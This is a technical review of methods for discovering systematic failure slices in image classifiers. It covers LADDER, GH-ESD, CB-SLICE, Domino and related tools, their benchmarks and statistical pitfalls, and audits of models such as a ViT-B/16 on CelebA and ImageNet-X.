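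GPT-4o reads these sentences, without seeing any images, and suggests attributes the classifier may rely on. It writes five test sentences for each attribute. LADDER scores every image by its similarity to the test sentences and collects the low-scoring images, which should lack the attribute. It counts these images as a failure if their error rate is at least ten percentage points above that of the class.

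A language model can pick up patterns that a list of keywords would miss. In one artificial dataset, every training image of one class had a yellow box to the left of a red box. The captions recorded this arrangement, and GPT-4o correctly suggested that the classifier relied on it. The same approach works on data stored with the images that doesn't describe their content. For a set of mammograms, LADDER used such data to find a 19.5-point accuracy gap between patients aged 70 or over and the rest, and a ten-point gap between two ways of encoding brightness in the image file, which few engineers would think to list.

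On chest X-rays, LADDER found the drain problem again. The classifier detected about 98% of collapsed lungs in images that seemed to show a chest drain, compared with 31% in the others. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water, the classifier recognised 97.3% of water birds that seemed to be flying and 68.6% of the rest.

These gaps probably overstate the effect of the attributes. LADDER sorts the images with the classifier's own embeddings, along directions chosen to separate right answers from wrong ones, so the sorting itself produces some of the gap. The study's repair experiments suggest how much. Ghosh and colleagues used separate labels for chest drains in those experiments, and the unrepaired classifier scored 60.3% on patients without one, about twice the 31%. The drain is a real problem for this classifier, but the size of the effect should be measured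 with labels that do not depend on the classifier.

Researchers often compare discovery methods using Precision@10. They match each planted slice with the most similar group that a method returned, then calculate the share of that group's ten highest-ranked images that belong to the slice. Ghosh and colleagues report that LADDER improves on earlier methods by 50% on medical images. Its advantage is less clear on ordinary photographs, where Zhang and colleagues list scores of 0.86 for LADDER and 1.00 for Domino on Waterbirds, and 0.85 and 0.90 on CelebA. LADDER seems most useful where experts have already written detailed reports.

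### Conditions about single objects

LADDER evaluates whole images, while GH-ESD, which Zhang and colleagues first posted under the name SliceLens, evaluates individual objects. GH-ESD describes conditions in phrases such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person" because tags such as "bicycle" and "occluded" do not record what is hiding the bicycle.

To score how well an object fits a condition, GH-ESD prompts the vision-language model with a yes-or-no question and compares the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no", rather than using the answer itself. In a test on part of the benchmark, these scores reached an average precision of 0.47, compared with 0.23 when the model was prompted for a number and 0.18 when "not sure" was allowed as a third answer.

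Zhang and colleagues rejected a correction like the Systematic Weakness Detector's for GH-ESD because it requires a stable list of tags with measurable error rates, and GH-ESD's conditions change with each task. GH-ESD relies instead on its check that errors rise with the score.

No existing benchmark had known slices at the level of single objects, so the researchers built one, called GESD, from more than 12,000 public images. They collected the errors of four object detectors and a segmentation model, which marks an object's exact outline. Three experienced researchers defined 42 slices, half for each task, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to them. On the detection half, GH-ESD had a Precision@10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the next-best method, a tag-based one called HiBug2, and 0.28 for an adapted version of an older method that clusters embeddings. When only the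 top five objects counted and both methods used the same language model, GH-ESD scored 0.78 and HiBug2 scored 0.77.

GH-ESD's clearer advantage is its shorter output. It returned 102 slices, of which 74% matched a known slice in meaning, and together they covered 90% of the known slices. HiBug2 returned 3,666 combinations of tags, which is too many for anyone to read. Of these, 36% matched, and they covered 71% of the known slices. However, Gemini both wrote GH-ESD's hypotheses and judged the matches, so its judgements may have been biased towards familiar phrasing.

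The benchmark is also easier than real use. To get a clean test, Zhang and colleagues replaced the models' predictions with the correct answers for every object outside the 42 slices. A real detector makes many other errors, some with no pattern, and a search has to tell these apart from the systematic ones.

Most of GH-ESD's success came from the language model's general knowledge, not the data. Hypotheses based only on a description of the task scored 0.62, compared with 0.21 for those based only on image captions. The difficulty of detecting bicycles lying on the ground, for example, is part of that general knowledge, and the three experts who defined the slices presumably knew about it too. This result is encouraging for common failures but provides little evidence about failures that would surprise an expert.

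### Failures in a model's own concepts

LADDER and GH-ESD use other models to describe a model's errors, and those other models can be wrong about why the errors happen. *CB-SLICE* avoids this by working with a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts named concepts and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. A bird classifier of this kind might predict "medium size" and "lake" before it predicts "water bird".

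Because the class depends only on the concepts, an engineer can overwrite one concept and watch the answer change. CB-SLICE does this systematically for the images that the model got wrong. If $\hat c_i$ is the predicted probability of concept $i$, and $\hat y$ the predicted distribution over classes, the concept's influence on an image is

$$T_i=(1-\hat c_i)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\hat y_{c_i=0}\,\|\,\hat y\right)+\hat c_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\hat y_{c_i=1}\,\|\,\hat y\right)$$

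Here $\hat y_{c_i=0}$ is the prediction after setting the concept to "absent", and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another. CB-SLICE averages each concept's influence over the misclassified images of each class and keeps the most influential concepts. It then clusters the errors by their scores on these concepts. To explain a cluster, it overwrites concepts again to find which ones would move an image out of the cluster.

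CB-SLICE may overlook concepts about which the model is confidently wrong because of the weighting in the formula. If the model is almost certain that a concept is present, the first term counts for very little, so the concept tends to have a low influence even when it is absent.

These explanations separate two kinds of failure that need different repairs. In one slice of Waterbirds, the model mistook land birds for water birds because it wrongly predicted that they were medium-sized, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds. Here the concept prediction needs fixing. In a slice of CelebA, where the task was to predict sex, the model got the concepts right but still misclassified blond men without big noses. About 1.5% of the men and 22% of the women were blond without big noses, so more images of such men might solve the problem.

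On four datasets with known failures, CB-SLICE had a Precision@10 between 0.83 and 1.00 when the two stages of its concept bottleneck model were trained together. The best rival on each dataset scored between 0.50 and 0.86. But CB-SLICE had the advantage of concept labels, and it explains the errors of the concept bottleneck model, not those of an ordinary downloaded checkpoint. Even if the user builds the concept bottleneck model on the downloaded encoder, the original checkpoint may fail for different reasons.

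### What a list leaves out

Naming an attribute does not help if no test images show it. In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) introduced PromptAttack, which generates the missing images. Engineers list attributes and their values, and a text-to-image model generates images of each selected combination. Ten two-valued attributes have 1,024 combinations, so PromptAttack tests a smaller set that contains, for example, every pair of values at least once. The classifier ResNet50 labeled one rare kind of minivan "police van" much more often than it did ordinary minivans. The method depends on the generator producing what the prompt describes. Metzen and colleagues used the median score across images to reduce the effect of inaccurate ones, but Gannamaneni and colleagues point out that generated images may differ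 from real ones in ways that affect the tested model.

Generated images cannot help with an attribute nobody listed. In the chest X-ray study by Bissoto and colleagues, 20 recorded attributes did not identify the groups on which the classifier did worst. For some failures, such a list is hard to write even in principle. Gannamaneni and colleagues searched only for missed pedestrians, not false alarms, because a list for false alarms would have to include most of the things a detector might mistake for a person.

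A fixed list still has practical advantages. Each finding has a name, and engineers can repeat the same search on the next checkpoint. Methods without a list lack these advantages, but they can find groups that nobody thought to list. Domino's top results on CelebA were unhelpful, but further down was a more coherent group of 2,307 photographs, apparently of athletes, with an error rate of 17.6%, about three times the average. The Systematic Weakness Detector's list for CelebA had nine attributes, none related to sport.

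## How far can a discovered failure be trusted?

CelebA has no label for athletes, so nobody can look up whether Domino's group of athletes is a real failure of the classifier or an accident of the search. The same problem arises for any group that a dataset's metadata doesn't cover. To test their methods, researchers plant failures and count how many each method recovers. The results show how reliable a method is in general, but anyone who wants to act on a particular finding still has to check it.

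### How often methods recover planted failures

To evaluate Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test settings. Each has a dataset, a model trained on it, and at least one labelled slice where the model's accuracy is more than ten points lower than elsewhere. Most use photographs, and the rest use chest X-rays or recordings of brain activity. The researchers planted failures by making a subgroup rare (1% to 10% of its class), by selecting images so that the label correlated with an unrelated attribute, or by giving some members of a subgroup the wrong label.

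Each method searched one set of images and then had to pick out members of the planted slice in another. Domino identified 36% of the planted slices, and earlier methods identified at most 23%. For photographs, Domino's top-ranked description was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the type of failure.

These figures somewhat understate how well the methods work, because a trained model also has failures that nobody planted, and the test doesn't count finding those as a success. Eyuboglu and colleagues repeated the test with simulated predictions whose errors were random outside the planted slice. Even then, an average of only 5.7 of Domino's ten highest-ranked images belonged to the slice when the method was tested on photographs.

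The public version of this benchmark, dcbench, has 886 settings built from CelebA and ImageNet. Yu and colleagues used it to compare their own algorithm, MCSD, with three others. One of them, PlaneSpot, compresses the tested model's embeddings to two dimensions and clusters them together with the model's confidence. The table shows what share of each method's ten highest-ranked images belonged to the planted slice, on average.

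| Method | Correlation (520 settings) | Rare subgroup (118) | Wrong labels (248) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |

That averages about 53% for MCSD and 43% for Domino over all 886 settings. Yu and colleagues also found that the model did better than its overall average on some of the benchmark's supposed error slices, so they kept only the worst slice in each setting. This may be why Domino scored higher on rare subgroups than on correlations here, whereas Eyuboglu and colleagues had generally found rare subgroups the hardest.

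Neither test can measure false alarms, because a group that matches no planted slice may still be a real failure. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues solved this in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) by using artificial images of simple shapes. They trained networks to detect squares after mislabelling chosen kinds of training image, such as those with both a square and a circle. They then checked that each network failed on those kinds and almost nowhere else. Across 100 such networks, PlaneSpot recovered 88% of the failures, Spotlight 79% and Domino 64%. Between 2% and 9% of the groups these methods reported were false.

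Photographs were much harder. On COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, PlaneSpot recovered 48% of the planted failures, Domino 38% and Spotlight 14%, even though Plumb and colleagues had relaxed the criteria for success. All the methods did worse when a network had several failures, and many of their misses came from merging two failures into one group. Most methods were also worse at finding narrow failures, such as "elephants with people", than broader ones, such as "zebras". A real checkpoint probably has many failures, some narrow, so tests with one planted failure are likely to overstate how well these methods work.

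*CB-SLICE* made a more recent comparison on four datasets with two known failures each, and measured the purity of the whole group as well as that of its top ten images. For an ordinary network trained on Waterbirds, about half of Domino's top ten images belonged to the known failure, but only 5% of the whole group did. A person who looked at the top ten might well spot the problem but would learn almost nothing about it from the error rate of the whole group. CB-SLICE's own groups had a purity of 66% to 95% when the two stages of its model were trained together. The method had an advantage, though, because it searches only misclassified images, and a planted failure produces many of those.

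Scores for the same method also vary widely between studies. Domino's Precision@10 on Waterbirds with the ordinary network was 0.53 in the CB-SLICE experiments, but Zhang and colleagues list it as 1.00. The difference may come from the data searched. The official Waterbirds validation set has many birds on the "wrong" background because it breaks the correlation between bird and background. The CB-SLICE experiments used validation images drawn from the training set, where such birds are scarce. Someone who downloads a checkpoint is more likely to be searching data where the revealing examples are scarce.

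The rankings are no more stable. In all four comparisons, the researchers' own method did best overall, and PlaneSpot, which won in its own study, came last in the one by Yu and colleagues. The comparisons could still have been fair, since Plumb and colleagues found that many methods depend heavily on their settings, which are hard to tune without a list of the true failures. But a published recovery rate is a poor predictor of how a method will do on a new model.

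### When the label is wrong

Some of a model's apparent errors are actually wrong labels, and these make up a larger share of the apparent errors as models become more accurate. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2023) cites a review in which experts examined 676 apparent mistakes by two of the best models of the time. In 298 of them (44%), the prediction was correct, the case was ambiguous, or the original label was wrong or problematic.

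Expert reviews are slow, so Peychev and colleagues automated the process and applied it to 962 models. Their program tries a series of explanations for each error, from the mildest to the most serious, and stops at the first that fits:

- The classes overlap. An African elephant is also a "tusker", which is a separate ImageNet class.
- The image shows several objects and has only one label. A photograph labelled "ox" may also show a barn and a fence.
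- The model confused two similar classes, such as a French horn and a cornet.
- The model named the closest available class for an object that has no class of its own. For a coral reef with butterflyfish in front of it, it might answer with another fish.
- The object is an unusual example of its class.
- The model predicted something that often appears alongside the labelled object. It might see skis in a picture of a ski mask and mountains.

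Missing labels for additional objects accounted for up to 60% of a model's errors under the original labels. Among the errors that remained after correcting for overlapping classes and missing labels, confusion between similar classes explained up to 88% for living things and up to 50% for man-made objects. The share of errors left over as unexplained failures fell as accuracy rose, so the better models made fewer and milder errors.

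The program is less dependable for spurious correlations, the errors that matter most here. Peychev and colleagues compared it with the expert panel on 378 errors from one model. It left 62 unexplained and agreed with the panel on 73% of the others. But of the 52 errors that the panel attributed to spurious correlations, it put only seven in that category and left 23 unexplained. It classifies an error as a spurious correlation only if the predicted class and a class in the image are one of 1,019 pairs known to appear together, so it would miss a model's reliance on lighting or background colour.

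For a single slice, a simpler remedy is to have people relabel the images without seeing the model's answers, and to accept every label that fits. They should also relabel the images the model got right, because rechecking only the errors can only lower the error rate, and the slice will look better than it is. The comparison images need relabelling too, because ImageNet has wrong labels throughout and the aim is to find out whether the model does worse on the slice than on other images.

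### When the slice is a product of chance

A search that examines many groups will find some with high error rates by luck. If a model has no systematic failures and someone tests $m$ independent slices at significance level $\alpha$, the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^m$$

*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) calculates that, when there are no real effects to find, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% significance level exceeds 64% for 20 tests and 99% for 100. Testing all 162 conditions and pairs in the Systematic Weakness Detector's search at that level would then produce about eight false alarms on average.

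Chance also inflates the error rates of the groups a search returns. Suppose a model has a 10% error rate everywhere, and someone divides test images into 162 separate groups of 50. Each group should contain about five errors, but the worst will typically contain about 11, an error rate of 22%. On new images from the same group, the rate would fall back to about 10%. Methods that define their own groups are at least as prone to this inflation, because they can choose a group's boundaries to fit the errors.

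The remedy is to search one part of the data and confirm the result on another. *SubROC* (2025), which searches for groups defined by recorded attributes, first finds candidate groups in one part. For each candidate, it then draws 1,000 random subsets of the second part, matched to the candidate in size and class balance, and counts how often a subset looks as unusual as the candidate. It corrects for the number of candidates with a procedure that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. This procedure remains valid when groups overlap, as slices usually do.

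That correction needs a complete list of candidates, which an engineer who keeps thinking of new slices to test does not have. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) suggests α-investing for this case. The engineer starts with a budget for false alarms, spends part of it on each test, and earns some back with each significant finding. Early tests matter most, so it makes sense to begin with the largest and most plausible slices.

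Correcting for the number of slices tested makes real failures easier to miss. *Context-Aware Testing* (2024) describes this trade-off and responds by testing a limited set of generated hypotheses instead of every possible slice. Splitting the data also leaves fewer images for testing each slice. If a slice makes up 1% of 5,000 images, half the data contains only about 25 of its members, and an observed error rate of 40% would have a standard error of about ten percentage points. Measuring the error rate of a rare slice with useful precision may therefore require collecting more images.

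Confirming a failure also requires a rule for assigning new images to the group. Spotlight's ball and Domino's mixture model provide one, but MCSD returns only a list of images, so Yu and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise similar images. When they chose settings for their case studies, they searched half of the validation data and checked the result on the other half. For image classifiers, they required accuracy in the group to be at least 15 points below overall accuracy.

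### When people misread what the images share

Held-out data can confirm that a group has a high error rate without showing that its description is right. To test the descriptions in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on COCO and ran Domino and PlaneSpot on images of five kinds of object, including giraffes and broccoli. For comparison, they drew random sets of the model's errors. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups and, for each group, described where they thought the model did badly.

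The researchers then gathered images that matched each description, whether or not the model had got them right. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was more than 20 points below its accuracy for that kind of object. Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had enough matching images to check.

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
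| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |
| All | 51% |

Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant, but PlaneSpot's was not. The percentages are imprecise, with standard errors of about seven or eight points, and specialists might do better than students on images from their own field. But a team that acted on every description would have been wrong about half the time, and about a quarter of the time even with Domino.

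Descriptions that fitted their group well were no more likely to be correct. Of the descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images shown, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions based on Domino or PlaneSpot. Participants also often disagreed. Three people described each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups found by the two algorithms. For 30%, they gave three different descriptions.

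Plumb and colleagues give an example of how a coherent group of errors can mislead. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A method that looks for errors may return only the other 10%. "Zebras with people" accurately describes this group, but the group leaves out all the similar pictures that the model got right, so someone who sees only the errors could wrongly conclude that the model cannot handle such pictures.

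This weakens the case for judging a slice by its coherence. Yu and colleagues give compactness more weight than the error rate when they compare methods, arguing that people need to be able to interpret the result. A compact group may well be easier to describe, but the findings of Johnson and colleagues suggest that ease of description is weak evidence that the model fails on everything the description covers.

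The solution is to write the description down as a hypothesis, collect new images that fit it without looking at the model's answers, and measure the model's error rate on them. Johnson and colleagues also recommend looking for counterexamples, images that fit the description but that the model got right, because existing tools tend to show users more of what they already believe. Very rare groups can't be tested this way. Johnson and colleagues left 44 descriptions out of their own study because they found fewer than 15 matching images for each.

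### When the attribute only accompanies the cause

A description of a failure can be accurate and still suggest the wrong cause. If a detector misses many pedestrians in dark clothing, the cause could be the clothing, or it could be distance, if most of those pedestrians were far from the camera. If the cause is distance, training on more images of people in dark clothing close to the camera would do little to fix the problem.

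Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, developed a check based on matching. Let $\mathcal X$ and $\mathcal Y$ be two groups of pedestrians that differ in the attribute of interest, and let $P$ measure how well the model recognises each pedestrian. The ordinary gap is the difference between the two averages:

$$\Delta_{\text{con}}=\mu[P(\mathcal X)]-\mu[P(\mathcal Y)]$$

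The algorithm matches each member of the smaller group with the pedestrian in the other group who is most similar on the remaining recorded attributes. It discards pairs that are too dissimilar and averages the difference in performance over the rest to get the matched gap, $\Delta_{\text{cf}}$. If the matched gap is about as large as the ordinary gap, the attribute probably contributes to the failure. If it is much smaller, something else that differs between the groups is probably the cause.

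Suppose the average score is 0.50 for pedestrians in dark clothing and 0.70 for those in bright clothing, a gap of 20 points. If the gap is only two points when pedestrians from the two groups are paired by similar distance, size and visibility, clothing explains little of the original gap. The unpaired pedestrians are worth examining, because they may share the attribute that explains it.

The researchers tried the method on 24,424 pedestrians in images from the driving simulator Carla, which records each pedestrian's distance, visibility, size and position. They tested whether a segmentation model did worse on some of the simulator's digital figures because of the figures themselves. Its performance differed between figures, but the figure was the cause in only some cases.

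Matching can account only for attributes in the table. A simulator records many of these exactly, but for ordinary photographs the table may come from CLIP, which makes labelling mistakes, and it may lack the true cause. A gap that stays large after matching is evidence, but not proof, that the attribute causes the failure. Retraining with more images of the group is a stronger test, as long as a second model gets the same number of randomly chosen images for comparison.

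A failure can still matter when matching makes the gap disappear. Children are smaller than adults, so matching pedestrians by size might remove the whole gap in detection rates between them. Size would then explain the failure, but the detector would still miss children more often than adults. A safety team has to deal with that failure whatever its cause, and needs to know the cause mainly to choose a repair.

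### Which claims survive

A claim that a model has an unusually high error rate on a certain kind of image can pass all of these checks if someone measures that rate on new images with reliable labels. The chest drain finding comes close to this standard because it is based on a radiologist's labels and on the model's successes as well as its mistakes. Nobody has tested Domino's group of athletes this way, by collecting photographs of athletes and measuring the classifier's error rate on them.

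Estimates of a failure's size are less reliable when they are based on the images the search returned, because the search selects for errors. Claims about causes also require matching or retraining. None of these methods supports the claim that a model has no further systematic failures. In tests on photographs by Plumb and colleagues, the best method missed about half of the failures that researchers had deliberately planted.

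## Which failures have been found in general image classifiers?

Gannamaneni and colleagues audited a checkpoint that many applications use as an encoder, and they could check their findings against CelebA's labels. The network is a ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that cuts an image into 16-by-16-pixel squares and calculates how they relate to each other. Its training images came from ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet with thousands more classes.

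### People in hats

All 202,599 photographs in CelebA show a person, so the researchers counted how often the model answered "person". ImageNet-21k mixes broad and narrow classes, so one portrait might have the label "person" and a similar one "bride" or "guitarist". The researchers therefore used a published hierarchy that groups narrow classes under broad ones, and took the model's top answer at the broadest level. That answer was correct for 94.44% of the photographs, which leaves about 11,260 errors.

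Photographs of people in hats who are not bald make up less than 5% of CelebA but contain about 38% of the model's errors. The model failed on 44% of these 9,795 photographs, compared with 3.6% of the rest. The worst slice, according to CelebA's own labels, was women wearing hats. The model failed on 69% of these 2,947 photographs, more than 12 times its average error rate. Together, the two slices imply that it failed on about a third of the men in hats.

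The most common wrong answers were "artifact", which covers man-made objects, and "pompadour", a hairstyle that the hierarchy places at the same level as "person". Gannamaneni and colleagues think the model answers "artifact" because it treats the hat as the main object in the picture. Their explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from the wrong answers and did not test it, for example by editing the hats out of the photographs. It also does not explain why the error rate was twice as high for women as for men. Women's hats may be larger or hide more of the face, but CelebA records only whether a person is wearing a hat.

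How serious the failure is depends on the use. "Artifact" correctly describes the hat, which is a man-made object, but the model wrongly ranked it above "person". A program that counts people by the model's top answer would miss most women in hats. Frozen reuse may avoid this problem, because the encoder's numbers could represent both the hat and the person, but the audit tested only the published output layer.

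### Three search methods on the same model

Gannamaneni and colleagues also ran Domino, Spotlight and the failure-direction method of Jain and colleagues on this model. They compared the top group from each method with the worst slices according to CelebA's labels, using the Jaccard similarity, the number of images in both groups divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

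A score of 1 means that the groups are identical, and 0 means that they share no images.

| Method | Images in top group | Error rate | Share of all errors | Similarity to women in hats | Similarity to people in hats, not bald |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 11,726 | 62% | 64% | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Spotlight | 4,050 | 92% | 33% | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Failure direction | 2,642 | 43% | 24% | 0.11 | 0.16 |

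(The 24% for the failure direction does not fit the group's size and error rate, which imply about 10%.)

The researchers considered the overlap low and suggested that the methods might have found weaknesses outside their list of attributes. They also criticised Domino for putting nearly two thirds of the model's errors in one group, since a single attribute is unlikely to explain that many.

But the similarity scores are low partly because the groups differ in size. Domino's top group is four times as large as the slice of women in hats, so its score could not have exceeded 0.25 even if it had included every one of them. The number of shared images can be recovered from the score and the two sizes:

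$$|A\cap B|=\frac{J\,(|A|+|B|)}{1+J}$$

By this calculation, at least 81% of the photographs in Spotlight's top group show someone in a hat, compared with 65% for the failure direction and 36% for Domino. The share in CelebA as a whole is about 5%. So Spotlight and the failure direction mostly found the hat problem, but neither isolated the women.

The failure-direction method also returned the caption "a photo of a person wearing a hat", which names the right attribute. Spotlight produces no captions, and the researchers found it hard to tell from sample images what set any of the three groups apart. That caption was probably the most useful result for an engineer with no list of attributes, even though its group had the lowest error rate of the three.

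The comparison also favours the researchers' own Systematic Weakness Detector, whose top seven slices included the six worst. They defined the "true" worst slices using the same nine attributes that their detector searches, so a method that found a real failure outside those attributes would have received no credit. Domino may have found such failures in two of its lower-ranked groups. One contains 2,317 photographs that Domino's captions link to fashion and runways, with an error rate of 25%. The other contains 2,565 linked to the postwar era, with an error rate of 11%. Both remain unconfirmed, as does Domino's group of athletes.

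### Cars, a fish and a wolf

In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues considered using the ResNet-18 that tended to miss race cars and car interiors to collect pictures of cars from the internet. It separated cars from everything else in ImageNet's validation images with a near-perfect AUC of 0.998, but no decision threshold gave both precision and recall above 85%. Cars are a small share of ImageNet, so even a very low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms relative to the number of cars.

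At the usual threshold, the model made 155 errors. Besides the race cars and car interiors, Domino found one group of cars driving off-road, one of vintage trucks, one of police vehicles, and a sixth with no clear theme. A user who set a high threshold to avoid false alarms could build a collection that lacked whole kinds of car.

These findings suggest possible failures but don't reliably measure them. The group of car interiors had only 15 images, and the researchers did not check the groups on new photographs. Some of the 155 errors were mistakes in ImageNet's labels, because several images labeled as something else do show cars.

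Jain and colleagues found failures within single ImageNet classes. The classifier's accuracy on tench, a fish that anglers often hold up for the camera, depended on whether a person was holding the fish. Its accuracy on red wolves depended on the colour of the coat. In both classes, the classifier seems to have relied on a spurious correlation.

To check such findings, the researchers compared accuracy on the test images closest to the "hard" caption with accuracy on those closest to the "easy" one. Accuracy was lower on the hard images. The check is not fully independent, because CLIP was used both to help choose the captions and to select the images that matched them.

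On CIFAR-10, the researchers used a deliberately weakened network. White cats on grass and black dogs were hard for it to classify, while brown cats and white or brown dogs indoors were easy. For this dataset, they also ran a test that didn't require finding matching photographs. They used an image generator to make new pictures from each failure direction, and the network did worst on those from the hard end.

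### Which attributes recur across models?

Findings about hats or tench may apply to only one model or class. To look for wider patterns, *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) labelled every ImageNet validation image with 16 attributes and compared about 2,200 models across those attributes.

Trained annotators compared each image with three typical images of its class, the ones a ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the most confidence. They ticked every attribute that differed and described the difference in words. Most images differed in several ways, so the researchers used a language model to select the ticked attribute that best matched the written description, and treated it as the image's main difference.

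| Attribute | How the image differs from typical ones | Images with this as the main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | Different pose or position in the picture | 15,031 |
| Background | Different background | 14,743 |
| Colour | Object has a different colour | 6,138 |
| Pattern | Object has a different pattern, such as stripes | 5,938 |
| Smaller | Object fills only a small part of the picture | 1,449 |
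| Shape | Object has a different shape | 675 |
| Partial view | Edge of the picture cuts off part of the object | 640 |
| Subcategory | Distinct type or breed within the class | 586 |
| Texture | Different surface, such as a shorn sheep | 283 |
| Larger | Object dominates the picture | 151 |
| Darker | Darker lighting | 123 |
| Object blocking | Another object hides part of it | 80 |
| Person blocking | A person or hand hides part of it | 60 |
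| Brighter | Brighter lighting | 45 |
| Style | Different medium, such as a sketch | 44 |
| Multiple objects | Another prominent object is present | 41 |

For each attribute and model, the researchers calculated an error ratio:

$$\text{error ratio}=\frac{1-\text{accuracy on images with the attribute}}{1-\text{overall accuracy}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the model is wrong as often on these images as it is overall. For a vision transformer with 84% accuracy, the ratios for texture, occlusion and subcategory were between 2.02 and 2.11, so it misclassified about a third of the images in each group, compared with 16% overall.

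Other models had similar weaknesses. In a comparison of 209 models, most struggled with subcategory, texture, objects blocking the view, multiple objects and shape. Most did relatively well on pose, pattern, background, colour and partial views. Models with similar overall accuracy also had similar accuracy on each attribute. This held for transformers and for convolutional networks, an older design that scans an image with small filters. It also held for models trained with labels and for self-supervised models, which learn from images without them.

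The best models had nearly closed the gap for sketches and other unusual styles, and for objects partly hidden by a person. A ResNet-50 trained with labels had an error ratio of 2.03 for images with multiple objects, compared with 1.22 for SimCLR, a self-supervised model of the same type. Models trained on more data were more accurate on every attribute, but training methods meant to make models more robust brought no clear improvement.

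Weaknesses also varied by type of object. The vision transformer had particular trouble with occluded vessels and snakes. Its errors on clothing and household goods were more closely associated with unusual styles, dark lighting and texture. Its errors on dogs were associated with unusual breeds and the presence of other objects.

### How solid are the shared weaknesses?

The evidence for several of these weaknesses comes from very few images. Object blocking is the main difference in only 80 images, and an error rate of one third on 80 images has a standard error of about five percentage points. Testing more models does not reduce this uncertainty, because every model is tested on the same 80 images. If those images are unusually hard, all 2,200 models will appear to have a problem with object blocking. The results for subcategory and texture are more reliable because they are based on 586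 and 283 images.

Wrong labels are a more serious concern. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared ImageNet's original labels with a later relabelling and found that the original labels were least accurate on the same attributes where the models were least accurate. If an image has the wrong label, every model that recognises the object correctly is marked wrong, which would make very different models appear to share a weakness. The researchers acknowledged that label errors might explain part of the pattern and left the question to future work.

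The good results for pose and background also need caution. Annotators ticked pose for about 80% of the images, so the label hardly distinguishes one image from another. An image whose main difference is its pose is probably typical in most other respects, so a low error rate on such images does not show that a model can recognise an object from any angle.

The annotations date from 2022, before encoders such as DINOv3, but they cover the same validation images that Volkov and colleagues relabelled in 2026. Researchers can therefore repeat the comparison with newer models and better labels, which would help separate the models' real weaknesses from errors in the test.

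### Side effects of data augmentation

Developers usually train image classifiers with data augmentation, which means randomly changing the training images so that the model learns to ignore the changes. They may crop an image, alter its colours or blur it. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues measured the effects by training many ResNet-50 networks that differed only in the strength of one augmentation and the random starting point.

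Each augmentation helped with the attributes it was designed for, but also changed others:

- Random cropping reduced the error ratios for pose and partial views, and unexpectedly for pattern, but raised the ratio for subcategory.
- Changing the colours reduced the ratios for colour and brightness, but raised the one for pose.
- Blurring reduced the ratios for texture and subcategory, but also raised the one for pose.

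Youbi Idrissi and colleagues concluded that augmentation can make a model less robust to unrelated attributes. Part of this effect may come from how the error ratios are calculated. Nearly every image has exactly one main difference, so the ratios, weighted by how common each attribute is, must average about 1. When one ratio falls, at least one other must rise, even if the error rate falls for every attribute. Pose is also the main difference in nearly a third of the images, which makes a small rise there easy to detect. To know whether colour augmentation harms recognition of unusual poses, a developer would need to compare the error rates themselves.

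### Spurious features inside a network

All of the findings so far come from test images that a model got wrong. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, instead looked for spurious correlations in the weights of a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet. The CelebA audit examined the same type of network.

The researchers first trained a second model, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate part of the network's calculations. At each layer, it represents the image using a few active features out of several thousand. To interpret each feature, they looked at the images that activate it most strongly. Some features correspond to colours or textures, and others to parts or whole objects, such as wheels or a school bus.

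The transcoder's weights show how strongly one feature tends to activate another in a later layer. If $d_s^{\,l}$ is what feature $s$ contributes to layer $l$, and $e_t$ is the pattern that activates feature $t$, the link between them is

$$\hat w_{s\to t}=P(s\text{ and }t\text{ both active})\,\Big\langle \sum_l d_s^{\,l},\,e_t\Big\rangle$$

The sum covers the layers between the two features. The angle brackets measure how well the contribution of $s$ matches the pattern for $t$. The probability in front weakens links between features that rarely appear together.

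To find spurious features for a class, the researchers started from the feature with the most influence on that class, then looked for others that were strongly linked to it but rarely active in pictures of the class. They took these pictures from ImageNet and two other collections so that the results would not depend on the peculiarities of one dataset. The method found graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", both of which match earlier work.

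Chen and colleagues also tested whether the links affect the network's answers. For each of 50 ImageNet classes, they replaced the ten most strongly linked features with their average values. Accuracy fell from 70% to 44%, compared with 66% when they replaced ten random features. So the links affect the network's answers, although this test covered strong links in general and not only the spurious ones.

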